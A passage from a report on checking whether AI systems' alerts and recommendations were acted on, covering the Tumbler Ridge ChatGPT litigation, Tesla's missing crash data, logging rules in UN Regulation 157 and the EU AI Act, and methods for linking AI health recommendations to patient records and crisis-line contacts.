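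The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, separately asked OpenAI for its policies and its records of the conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, so even if the commissioner wins, the documents may reveal little about how OpenAI decides when to call the police.

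On 21 September the province sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence among other things and demanding the chat logs. OpenAI had already argued that earlier lawsuits over the shooting belonged in Canada because much of the evidence and many of the witnesses were there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) lists police officers, school officials and mental-health providers among the witnesses. OpenAI has a point about the evidence, because a full account of a missed escalation needs records from both the company and those it could have alerted, and no single court can easily compel both in this case.

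OpenAI also tried to keep the logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reason to override public access to court records. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored electronic communications. But neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI hadn't shown that the American law applied to ChatGPT.

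The judge allowed redactions of one name and of practical instructions for making weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the unredacted complaints are due on the public record on 8 December, and that the parties have about three weeks from the order to propose redactions to the complete logs. So as of 5 December, the full logs were before the court but not yet public.

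The conversations will show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read, but not what the reviewers wrote about them or why managers decided as they did. The province's complaint alleges that reviewers recommended contacting the authorities, and OpenAI's internal case file would be the best evidence for or against that allegation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

OpenAI doesn't deny having the Tumbler Ridge conversations. In a lawsuit over a fatal car crash, Tesla incorrectly told the victims' lawyers for more than a year that it didn't have the record they wanted.

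In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of its camera and sensor data. An expert can use the snapshot to reconstruct what Autopilot detected and did in the seconds before the crash.

*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes a police investigator who took a car's Autopilot computer as evidence, but its data were in a format that only Tesla could decode. He took the computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the file was corrupted. Tesla sent him one video and some data from the dashboard system, and he closed the case without the snapshot from the Autopilot computer.

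Judge Beth Bloom set out the later dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Starting in May 2023, the victims' side asked for the crash data. Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, and had found no snapshot, so it concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the victims' lawyers got the car's computers from the police. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, and Tesla had held it since then.

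The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. Bloom found only that Tesla had been negligent. She ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data, but refused to decide the case against it as a punishment.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The award was about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

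A company may honestly say it has no record of an alert because someone searched the wrong index. The checker should ask which systems the company searched and which identifiers it used. The company should then run the same search for a known alert, such as one from a test account. If the search doesn't find that one either, its failure to find the original alert isn't evidence that no record exists.

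One of the victims' experts, a hacker who took Tesla computers apart as a hobby, told the lawyers that the car sends its crash data as a single package, so if Tesla had received the one video it admitted having, it had received everything. A checker can sometimes reason the same way about alerts. A company that can show the text of an alert it sent probably has the log of sending it.

The victims' lawyers could prove all this only because the police had kept a second copy in an evidence store for five years. With chatbots, there is rarely a second copy of a flag or a reviewer's decision outside the company.

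### What UN Regulation 157 requires of cars

UN Regulation 157 requires some cars to record their handoffs to the driver. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they can't continue. Each car must have a recorder that stores these signals with their time and cause. The regulation didn't cover the car in the Benavides case, because Autopilot requires the driver to supervise it constantly and the United States doesn't apply the regulation.

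The events in the recorder correspond closely to those in a parental alert.

| What the car records | Rough equivalent for a parental alert |
|---|---|
| Someone switches the system on or off, and how | Someone turns alerts on or off, or unlinks the accounts |
| The system asks the driver to take over, and why | The company sends an alert, and for what kind of concern |
| The driver takes over by steering, braking or accelerating | The parent confirms having seen the alert |
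| The car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop | The company tries another channel or contact |
| A severe failure occurs | Detection or messaging stops working |

The data must survive a serious crash, and the maker has to protect them against tampering. They must also be readable through a standard connection, so an investigator doesn't depend on the maker to decode them. The record is small and contains no video, so it couldn't have replaced Tesla's snapshot, but it can show whether and when the car issued a request for help.

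No one has written an equally specific list for chatbots. Writing one would be harder, because a driver's hands on the wheel are much easier to detect than a parent's response to a text message.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act has more general duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article doesn't list them for most systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include who checked the results, which comes close to requiring a record of human review.

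Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation using the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Zhao notes that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes software that prioritises emergency calls or triages patients. A general chatbot that alerts parents probably falls outside both annexes, so the Act may not require a log of its alerts, which are the kind this report has mostly discussed.

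Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, and the shooting came eight months later. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the June logs before the shooting. In the Tesla case, the victims' side asked for the data four years after the crash.

Two standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act. Zhao reported that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging in September 2026. He found that the drafts he could read specified what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim. A company could follow such a standard and still be unable to prove that it had sent an alert. Following a standard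 also gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with the Act until the standard is finished and the EU formally publishes a reference to it.

### Keeping less and still being able to check

There are good reasons to want companies to keep fewer records. A log of teenagers' conversations about suicide would do great harm if it leaked, and users may be less candid if they know a company keeps everything for years. Courts can also demand any records that exist. In the copyright case, the judge contrasted ChatGPT users with people whose phones had been wiretapped, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. The law firm Jones Walker concludes that privacy arguments won't automatically keep such logs out of a lawsuit.

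Most of the checks described so far don't need the text of the conversation, however. To find out whether an alert went out on time, a checker needs the case identifier, the times of the flag and the review, the reviewer's decision, and the delivery result. A company could keep these *event records* for years and delete the text much sooner. Microsoft's standard audit log for its Copilot assistant worked roughly like this in 2025. It recorded who had used Copilot, when, and which files it had drawn on, but not the conversation text, and kept the entries for 180 days. Even without the text, an event record can reveal that someone was in a crisis, so access to it still needs limits.

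Judging rejected cases and finding missed ones still takes the text of conversations. A company can limit how much text it keeps, as in this invented example of a chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month:

| What the company keeps | Conversations per month | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Event records, without text | 100,000 | Two years |
| Text of flagged conversations | 1,200 | Six months |
| Text of a random sample of the others | 1,000 | Six months |
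| All remaining text | 97,800 | 30 days |

At any time, the company holds the text of about 13,200 conversations under the six-month rules. If it kept every conversation for six months, it would hold 600,000.

Reading only a sample can leave many missed cases undetected. Suppose trained reviewers read one month's sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed case. They can then be about 95% confident that the software missed fewer than 3 in 1,000, but that still allows for nearly 300 missed cases among the 98,800 unflagged conversations. A larger sample would narrow the range, but reviewers would see more people's conversations. I expect reasonable people to disagree about how large the sample should be.

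The company can store the conversation text and give outsiders only the hashes, as in Hua and colleagues' scheme. To check a sample, the verifier can read the text on the company's premises and leave with only the counts. The verifier, not the company, should choose which conversations to read.

### Questions to ask before signing

A buyer has the most influence before signing, so they should ask for a demonstration then if possible. The vendor can run one test escalation and hand over every record the test produced.

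1. Does the export include safety flags, reviewers' decisions (including decisions not to act) and sent notifications? If not, who can see them, and under what conditions?
2. How far back does the export go, and which of us will copy it before it expires?
3. What remains after a user deletes a chat or uses a temporary one? What remains under a zero-retention contract?
4. Which actions can the agent take that the hooks don't record? The vendor should mention subagents, command lines and members of staff who use the agent's account.
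5. Are consent, approval and the reason for an escalation separate fields, or does someone have to find them in the text?
6. Will the same case identifier appear in your log, our log and the recipient's?
7. Can the phone carrier, mail provider or help desk send its records straight to our checker?
8. How soon after a complaint will you stop deleting the relevant records? With a 30-day limit, an answer of "after our legal team has reviewed it" could be too late.
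9. Will you tell us before you change the retention terms or the format of the logs?
10. If you can't produce a record that you promised to keep, what do you owe us?

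## Linking AI recommendations to health records

When an AI tool recommends a test or a referral, the evidence that the step was carried out often comes from someone other than the tool's developer. The clinic that orders the test, the laboratory that runs it and the specialist who sees the patient each keep records for their own purposes. A checker therefore usually has more independent evidence than a parent who suspects a missed alert and has little to compare with the company's own log.

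A clinician in Kenya named Njeri credits AI Consult, an AI tool that checks her notes, with catching a child's condition that she would have missed on any other day (Michigan Public, 2026). She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication. A case like this should leave an alert, a referral, a specialist's note and a prescription, and a checker could look for all four. Njeri also says the child would otherwise have gone home. No record can confirm that, so a checker who wants to know what the tool changed has to look at other patients.

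### Joining the records

The basic method has four steps.

1. Store each AI output with the patient's identifier, the visit's identifier, the time, the tool's version and whether anyone saw the output. Outputs that recommend nothing belong in the file too, because some of them will be mistakes.
2. Define the action that counts and the time allowed for it before looking at any results.
3. Search the receiving organisation's records for each patient, and take the first qualifying action within the time allowed. Leave out appointments that somebody booked before the recommendation.
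4. Read the full records of the patients for whom the search found nothing, and of a sample of those for whom it found something.

The trial protocol *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* has a good definition of referral completion. (Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes.) Of the people whose disease truly needs a referral, the researchers will measure the share who attend the central eye clinic within eight weeks of screening. People referred by mistake therefore don't lower the completion rate if they don't attend.

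It is harder to define when a recommendation for a follow-up scan has been carried out. If a radiologist notices a spot on a lung and recommends another scan in 6 to 12 months, somebody has to decide whether a scan at 13 months counts. In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) allowed a third more or less time than the radiologist had stated, which would be 4 to 16 months in this example. Most of the recommendations they studied gave no time.

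It may also be unclear which later scan was done in response to the recommendation. In *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (Park, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), medical students read 5,807 later reports for 586 patients and found a follow-up for 417 of the patients (71.3%). The researchers then gave most of the same task to GPT-4o. It found about 83% of the genuine follow-ups, and about 84% of those it reported were right, which was close to the agreement between the students. It did worse when it was given the whole original report. In one case it accepted a chest X-ray as the follow-up to a recommended abdominal scan because both reports mentioned pneumonia. Such software can shorten the reading in step 4, but someone still has to check its answers.

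The times in a health record can also give the wrong order of events. At the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. The record would then show an alert followed by a prescription, although the patient had received the prescription first.

### Acknowledged, ordered, received

Studies of AI recommendations often report a single figure for "adherence" or "follow-up". The figure may count alerts that a clinician acknowledged, recommended actions that somebody ordered, or recommended actions that the patient received.

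The difference was large in the first big study of AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health runs in its Nairobi clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When the tool finds a serious problem in the notes, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, so a log of acknowledgements would always show near-perfect compliance.

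Penda's more useful measure was the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of at least one part of the notes was red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. In the first weeks, the share was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who had to acknowledge the alerts fixed hardly more problems than clinicians who never saw them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

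Even this measure only tracks care up to the clinician's order. If a clinician changes a prescription and the alert turns green, the patient may still never take the medicine. The software also assesses only the notes, so a clinician could clear some alerts just by typing more.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that also followed the patients. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics in 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in then judged whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or missed a referral.

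Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and better treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If a company reported only the better treatment plans, it would be accurate about what clinicians ordered, but readers might well assume that patients had recovered faster.

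At some steps, most patients did not go on to the next one. In the group with the tool, clinicians classed 1,447 people as at risk of type 2 diabetes and tested 74 of them (5.1%). Without the tool, clinicians tested 5.8% of the people they classed as at risk.

Hospitals that track follow-up scans sometimes count scheduled and completed scans together. Mass General Brigham's *New System of Care Improves Imaging Follow-Up and Reduces Diagnostic Errors* reports that one of its hospitals "resolved" 84.7% of actionable recommendations after introducing a tracking system, compared with 59.6% at a sister hospital without one. A recommendation counted as resolved if the follow-up was performed or scheduled. The figure may therefore include patients who booked a scan but didn't turn up, and it doesn't show how many there were.

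By contrast, the ACCESS trial in Baltimore counted completed visits. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes how 81 young people with diabetes had an automated eye examination during a clinic visit. The AI found signs of disease in 25, and staff told them at once to see an eye care provider. Sixteen of the 25 (64%) saw one within six months.

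| Study | What the main figure counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Visits in which a red alert remained at the end | Whether patients followed the revised plan |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failures within 14 days | Benefits or harms that appear later |
| Mass General Brigham | Scans performed or scheduled | How many scheduled scans took place |
| Wolf and colleagues | Visits to an eye care provider within six months | Whether treatment followed and worked |

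### When nobody follows the recommendation

When a recommended scan never happens, a database of scans can't show whether it was overlooked or sensibly decided against. White and colleagues traced 593 recommendations that radiologists had made to a large primary care practice in Boston, and read the records to tell the two apart. Tracing an AI's recommendations poses the same problem.

| What had happened | Recommendations |
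|---|---|
| Action performed, found by searching appointments and test reports | 410 |
| Action performed, found only by reading the full record | 27 |
| Clinician took a different action instead | 28 |
| Clinician judged the action unnecessary | 45 |
| Patient died or refused | 4 |
| Radiologist had not in fact recommended any follow-up | 4 |
| No evidence that anyone had dealt with it | 75 |

The search alone gives a completion rate of 69.1%, and adding the 27 completed actions it missed raises this to 73.7%. White and colleagues report a headline figure of 87.4% because they treated everything except the last row as closed. That is a fair measure of whether a practice keeps track of its recommendations, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 87.4% of patients had the recommended scan or referral. The completion rate defined earlier excludes cases that didn't need the action. It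 is 85.5% (465 of 544) after removing the 45 unnecessary recommendations and the four that didn't exist, and counting the 28 alternatives as completed.

Many of the 45 recommendations were conditional. For example, a radiologist might recommend another scan if the patient smokes, when her family doctor knows that she doesn't. AI tools will often lack this kind of information too, because they see only what somebody has typed in.

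White and colleagues accepted any reason that a doctor had written down, even a bad one. Agweyu and colleagues were stricter and had a panel of family doctors review 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult and the clinician's response to each. The panel rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

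The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified. Even if every outright refusal was a mistake, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Most of these were presumably partial responses that left out something important. Counting partial adherence as success would therefore give a success rate of 76.8%, which is far too favourable.

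Expert judgement also has limits. Korom and colleagues had two doctors independently rate 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a significant error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings still suggest that ignoring an alert is often harmless. The doctors found a significant diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of visits that ended in green.

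False alarms complicate eye referrals too. In the ACCESS trial, a retina specialist reviewed the AI's images, and the error rates from that review imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were wrong. Some of the nine patients who didn't see an eye care provider may therefore not have needed the referral, although they couldn't have known that at the time.

The simplest way to tell whether a doctor decided against a recommended scan or overlooked it is to ask at the time. Imaging Technology News describes a hospital tool that asks the referring doctor whether a recommended scan is clinically necessary, then calculates the completion rate only for scans judged necessary. If a scan hasn't taken place a month after it was due, the tool alerts staff, who contact the patient and the doctor. Doctors could raise the completion rate by marking difficult cases as unnecessary, so a checker should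 ask for the completion rates for both all recommended scans and the necessary ones, and have an independent clinician read a sample of the "unnecessary" cases.

### Exact and probabilistic matching

*Exact matching* joins two records when they share an identifier, such as a hospital number. It works very well inside one system. In the trial at Penda's clinics, the researchers linked all but 13 of more than 10,000 visits to a health record.

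Linking records works less well between databases. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, a hospital study, joined emergency triage records to later clinical records by visit number and linked 2,247 of 2,518 (89.2%). The other 271 had a missing or inconsistent number, or no later record existed. The researchers could leave these out because they were predicting which patients would become critically ill. Someone checking whether patients received care can't, because a missing later record may mean that the patient never received it.

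Without a shared number, a checker has to rely on details such as name, sex, date of birth and postcode, which can change or contain errors. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* mentions typing mistakes, new addresses and surnames that change on marriage. *Probabilistic matching* allows for this by weighing how strongly each detail suggests that two records belong to the same person. It compares how often the detail agrees in records of the same person with how often it agrees by chance.

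Suppose a woman's referral and a record at an eye clinic list the same sex and date of birth but different postcodes. The figures below are invented.

| Detail | Probability if the same person | Probability if different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex agrees | 99% | 50% | 2 |
| Date of birth agrees | 97% | 0.005% | 19,400 |
| Postcode differs | 15% | 99.9% | 0.15 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 5,800, so this combination is 5,800 times as likely if the records belong to one person as it is if they belong to two. Most software equivalently adds the logarithms of the ratios. Whether 5,800 is enough depends on the size of the database. If the woman is one of 500 patients at a small clinic, the odds are about 12 to 1 that the record is hers. If she is one of 100,000 in a regional database, the odds are about 17 to 1 that it belongs to somebody else, because several other women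 in a database that large will share her birthday. If the postcode had agreed (85% for the same person, 0.1% for different people), the odds in the large database would be about 330 to 1 that the record is hers.

The calculation assumes that the details are independent, which is not true for twins, who share a birth date and often an address. Real systems therefore use names as well and send doubtful pairs to a person. They also need a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A low threshold gives more *false matches*, which join two people's records, and a high one gives more *missed matches*, which leave one person's records unlinked. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses* found false-match rates of up to 40% in rural Tanzania at the lowest threshold tested.

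### Correcting the rate for linkage errors

Suppose a company's AI refers 1,000 patients to eye specialists, and 600 go. The checker's search finds 85% of the patients who went, but it also mistakes someone else's appointment for a visit by 2% of those who didn't. The checker therefore counts 510 real visits and 8 false ones, and reports a completion rate of 51.8% when the true rate is 60%.

In general, let *p* be the true completion rate, *s* the share of real visits that the search finds (its *sensitivity*) and *f* the share of non-attenders for whom it wrongly shows a visit. Then:

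observed rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With these figures, that is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.518. Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here (0.518 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 0.60, the true rate.

Reading the records by hand can replace the formula, but only if the checker reads the records of patients with and without a match. Of the 482 patients without a match, 90 had seen a specialist. A checker who reads only this group and finds all 90 will report 608 visits, which still includes the 8 false matches.

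The checker needs to know *s* and *f* to use the correction. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014) show in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* how to estimate them from people whose outcome is already known. Their example is a study that searched Australia's national death index for 85,203 people who had been in prison in New South Wales. Other records showed that 311 of them had died in prison and that 7,558 were alive in prison when the study ended. The search found 275 of the 311 deaths (88.4%) and wrongly reported 23 of the 7,558 as dead (0.3%). It found 5,137 deaths in the whole group, which the correction raised to 5,540.

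Someone checking eye referrals could do the same with a clinic's sign-in sheets. Everyone on the sheets attended, so the share of them that the search finds is an estimate of *s*. The checker could estimate *f* from people who said they hadn't gone when staff phoned them, if the checker believes them.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as these estimates. In the eye example, if *s* is between 80% and 90%, the true completion rate could be between about 57% and 64%. Moore and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected result as the main finding and using the correction to show how much linkage errors might matter.

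They also advise researchers to worry more about false links than missed ones. That is right for rare events such as deaths, but missed links usually matter more in referral studies, where rates are much higher. If only 2% of patients had seen a specialist, the same search would give a rate of 3.7%, and most of the visits it found would belong to other people. If 60% had seen one, missed links would lower the result by nine percentage points and false links would raise it by less than one.

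Errors are a more serious problem when they are more common in some groups than in others. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* notes that vulnerable or deprived people can have lower match rates. Suppose 60% of patients from both rich and poor districts see a specialist, but the search finds 95% of the visits in the rich districts and 75% in the poor ones. With *f* still at 2%, the observed rates are 57.8% and 45.8%. A company might then spend money persuading poorer patients to attend when it should be fixing its address data. The checker should therefore estimate *s* separately for each group the report compares.

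### Care outside the linked system

A patient may also get care somewhere that the checker's databases don't cover. White and colleagues found that 10 of the 75 unresolved recommendations were for patients who appeared to have left the hospital's system soon after the first scan, and some of them may have had the follow-up elsewhere.

The correction for linkage errors doesn't account for visits outside the linked clinics. Suppose that, of the 600 patients who saw an eye specialist, 60 used one outside those clinics. The search finds only 85% of the remaining 540, and the observed rate drops to 46.7%. A checker who tested the search on the linked clinics' own sign-in sheets would still estimate *s* at 85%, so the corrected rate would be about 54%, six points too low.

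Insurance claims can fill part of the gap because they include visits to many different providers, but they leave out visits that patients pay for themselves. If no such source exists, the checker can restrict the study to patients who have regularly used the same health system, or ask a sample of the unmatched patients whether they went elsewhere. If neither is possible, the accurate label for an unmatched patient is "no visit found in these databases".

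A follow-up scan may also be missing because the patient died before it was due. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a national study of patients with spots on the lung, reports that more than 30% had no follow-up chest scan within a year of the diagnosis, and that 7% of all the patients had died by then. A checker needs the dates of death to know how many of the missing scans were due to deaths.

### Triage advice and later visits

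Symptom checkers and triage chatbots tell people whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Their advice should be easy to check against hospital records, but few studies have done so for AI tools.

The best example of the method is a study of advice from human doctors. In British Columbia, people who call a provincial health line may speak to a doctor by video or phone, and researchers linked the doctors' advice to the callers' later use of health services. *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance (HEiDi) virtual physician advice* reports that 70% of those advised to go to an emergency department went within 48 hours. The share was markedly lower in rural areas. Fewer than half of those advised to see a doctor in the community did so within seven days.

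Callers whom the doctor told to see a family doctor immediately were about as likely to go within the week as those told to go within seven days. The researchers suspect that many people in the province can't get an appointment. If so, a low completion rate is a poor measure of whether callers accepted the advice, and a chatbot giving the same advice would probably do no better.

Researchers studying AI tools mostly have to rely on what users say they will do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* analysed 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a free public online symptom checker. The sessions recorded whether users intended to seek care, but the researchers could not find out who did, because the website isn't attached to any health system and they had only anonymous session logs. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled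 AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider field, also found that studies of self-triage relied largely on users' intentions.

Linking recommendations to health records would require an identifier that the user agrees to provide, such as an insurance number. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, and some people use an anonymous symptom checker because they don't want a record. Linking is much easier for a health insurer or hospital that offers its own triage chatbot, because its users have already signed in.

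### How much of the care to credit to the AI

Even a perfectly measured completion rate doesn't show that the AI caused the visits. White and colleagues describe a patient whose chest X-ray showed enlarged lymph nodes. The radiologist recommended another X-ray in four to six weeks. A week later the patient came to the emergency department with chest pain and a fever, and doctors repeated the X-ray and added a scan. The recommendation looks completed, but the patient would have had both tests without it.

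A study needs a comparison group to show how many visits would have happened anyway. The ACCESS trial had one, but Wolf and colleagues' comparison of the 64% in the AI group with 22% in the control group is misleading, because the two percentages cover different kinds of patients. The 64% is a share of only the 25 patients who had just learned that they might have eye disease. In the control group, staff referred all 82 patients for an eye examination without testing them first, and 18 went.

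Among all patients, 16 of 81 in the AI group (20%) saw an eye care provider after a positive result, and 18 of 82 in the control group (22%) saw one. So the AI doesn't seem to have sent more people to eye care providers. It examined all 81 patients on the spot and directed visits to those more likely to need them, whereas none of the 18 control patients who went had the disease. This is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the AI tripled the number of people who follow a referral.

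*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined ACCESS with five other studies. On average, patients referred after AI screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those in the comparison groups, a difference of 24 percentage points. The review describes this as one more completed referral for about every four patients screened, but the figure applies to patients referred, who are usually far fewer.

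The studies behind the average differ widely. They allowed between two weeks and a year for the visit, and in one American study attendance rose from 32.6% at three months to 55.4% at twelve. That study also phoned patients to book their appointments, and a Thai study sent text reminders, so neither result can be attributed to the AI alone. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

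A trial in Rwanda, also in the review, came closest to isolating a cause. The AI assessed everyone's eyes. Patients with signs of disease heard the result either immediately or three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% attended a follow-up visit, compared with 39.6% in the second. The extra visits came from telling people sooner, and a human grader in the clinic might have achieved the same increase.

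Linkage errors also shrink the measured difference between groups. If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups, the true difference is multiplied by *s* − *f*. With the error rates used above, a true difference of 15 points, between 60% and 45%, would appear as about 12.5 points, which makes the AI look slightly less useful than it is.

Unequal errors can instead create a false difference between groups. Suppose the AI tool books its patients directly into the hospital's own eye clinic, while patients in the comparison group find their own specialists. The search will find nearly all the visits in the first group and miss many in the second, so the AI could appear to raise attendance when it has only changed where patients go. This may have happened in another American study in the review, which reported attendance of 35.5% with AI and 12.0% without, but counted only appointments at the university's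 own eye institute.

Running the tool silently for the comparison group, as Penda did, avoids comparing unlike patients, because the checker can link the same kind of recommendation to health records in both groups. Parkland Health, a hospital system in Dallas, has the data for a similar check. Morton reports in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* that Parkland's AI ran silently for three months and flagged 9,600 scans whose reports recommended a follow-up, while the existing manual system flagged 1,145. The researchers haven't yet shown whether flagging leads to completed scans. Linking the silent flags to later scans would show what share of patients had the follow-up without a prompt from the AI. Once staff start acting on the flags, the checker can subtract that share from the new completion rate.

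Software that runs silently during a comparison may detect a dangerous condition without alerting anyone. Before starting, a hospital should decide which findings are serious enough to pass on anyway, and the checker should count those patients separately.

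## Asking people whether they reached the help they were referred to

When a chatbot refers someone to a crisis line, usually only that person can say whether the referral led to a call. An eye clinic records who came, so a checker can search for a patient's visit, but a crisis line promises confidentiality and a caller may never give a name. Suppose a chatbot shows a distressed man the number 988 at 23:10, and he calls it at 23:40 from his sister's phone. The chatbot company has a record of showing the number and the crisis line has a record of a call, but nothing connects the two.

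### What helplines count

It isn't clear how far crisis services record which of their contacts came from chatbots. In *988's Vital Missing Piece*, Draper lists what American states routinely report about the 988 crisis line: contacts answered, waiting times, abandoned calls, transfers to backup centres, emergency call-outs and demographics. The list doesn't include where people found the number, although individual centres may ask without publishing the answers.

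The same uncertainty applies to Samaritans, the British helpline, and to ThroughLine, a referral service that helps supply Character.AI's crisis resources. (A reporter for Crisis Now needed several clicks to reach those resources.) A checker would have to ask each organisation whether it records where each contact came from, whether "a chatbot" is a possible answer, and how many people leave the question blank.

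A helpline could count chatbot referrals without identifying anyone by giving each chatbot its own phone number or text keyword and publishing monthly totals. The totals would miss users who dialled the ordinary number and include friends who got the special number from a user.

To turn such a total into a rate, the checker also needs the number of people the chatbot referred. California's reports on companion chatbots won't include this number, because they will count notices rather than users. Zuromski and colleagues recommend that researchers work with both the chatbot companies and the crisis organisations, since each has only part of the evidence.

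### Five ways to measure contact

| Measure | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the number or link | The user opened the dialler or the helpline's page | The user hangs up before anyone answers, or calls from another phone |
| Question in the app some hours later | Whether the user reports trying the service | Most users may not answer, and "trying" is vague |
| Follow-up phone call | Whom the user reached, what happened, or what prevented it | It needs consent and a phone number |
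| Survey of chatbot users | What people remember of the referral and did next | Volunteers may be unusual, and memories fade |
| Helpline's own count | Contacts that got through | It often lacks the source, and never includes people who didn't call |

Counting clicks covers everyone, including people who ignore questions. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes an anonymous self-test on the Dutch suicide helpline's website. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The researchers used clicks on a direct link to the helpline as the main outcome of a trial. A click shows only that the person tried to reach the helpline, because they may give up while waiting.

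Follow-up interviews can show what people did after a referral. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, includes a study of 376 people interviewed by phone after calling the American helpline. Of those the helpline had referred elsewhere, 44% had used mental health care. These people had already called a helpline, so the figure can't show how many chatbot users would call one.

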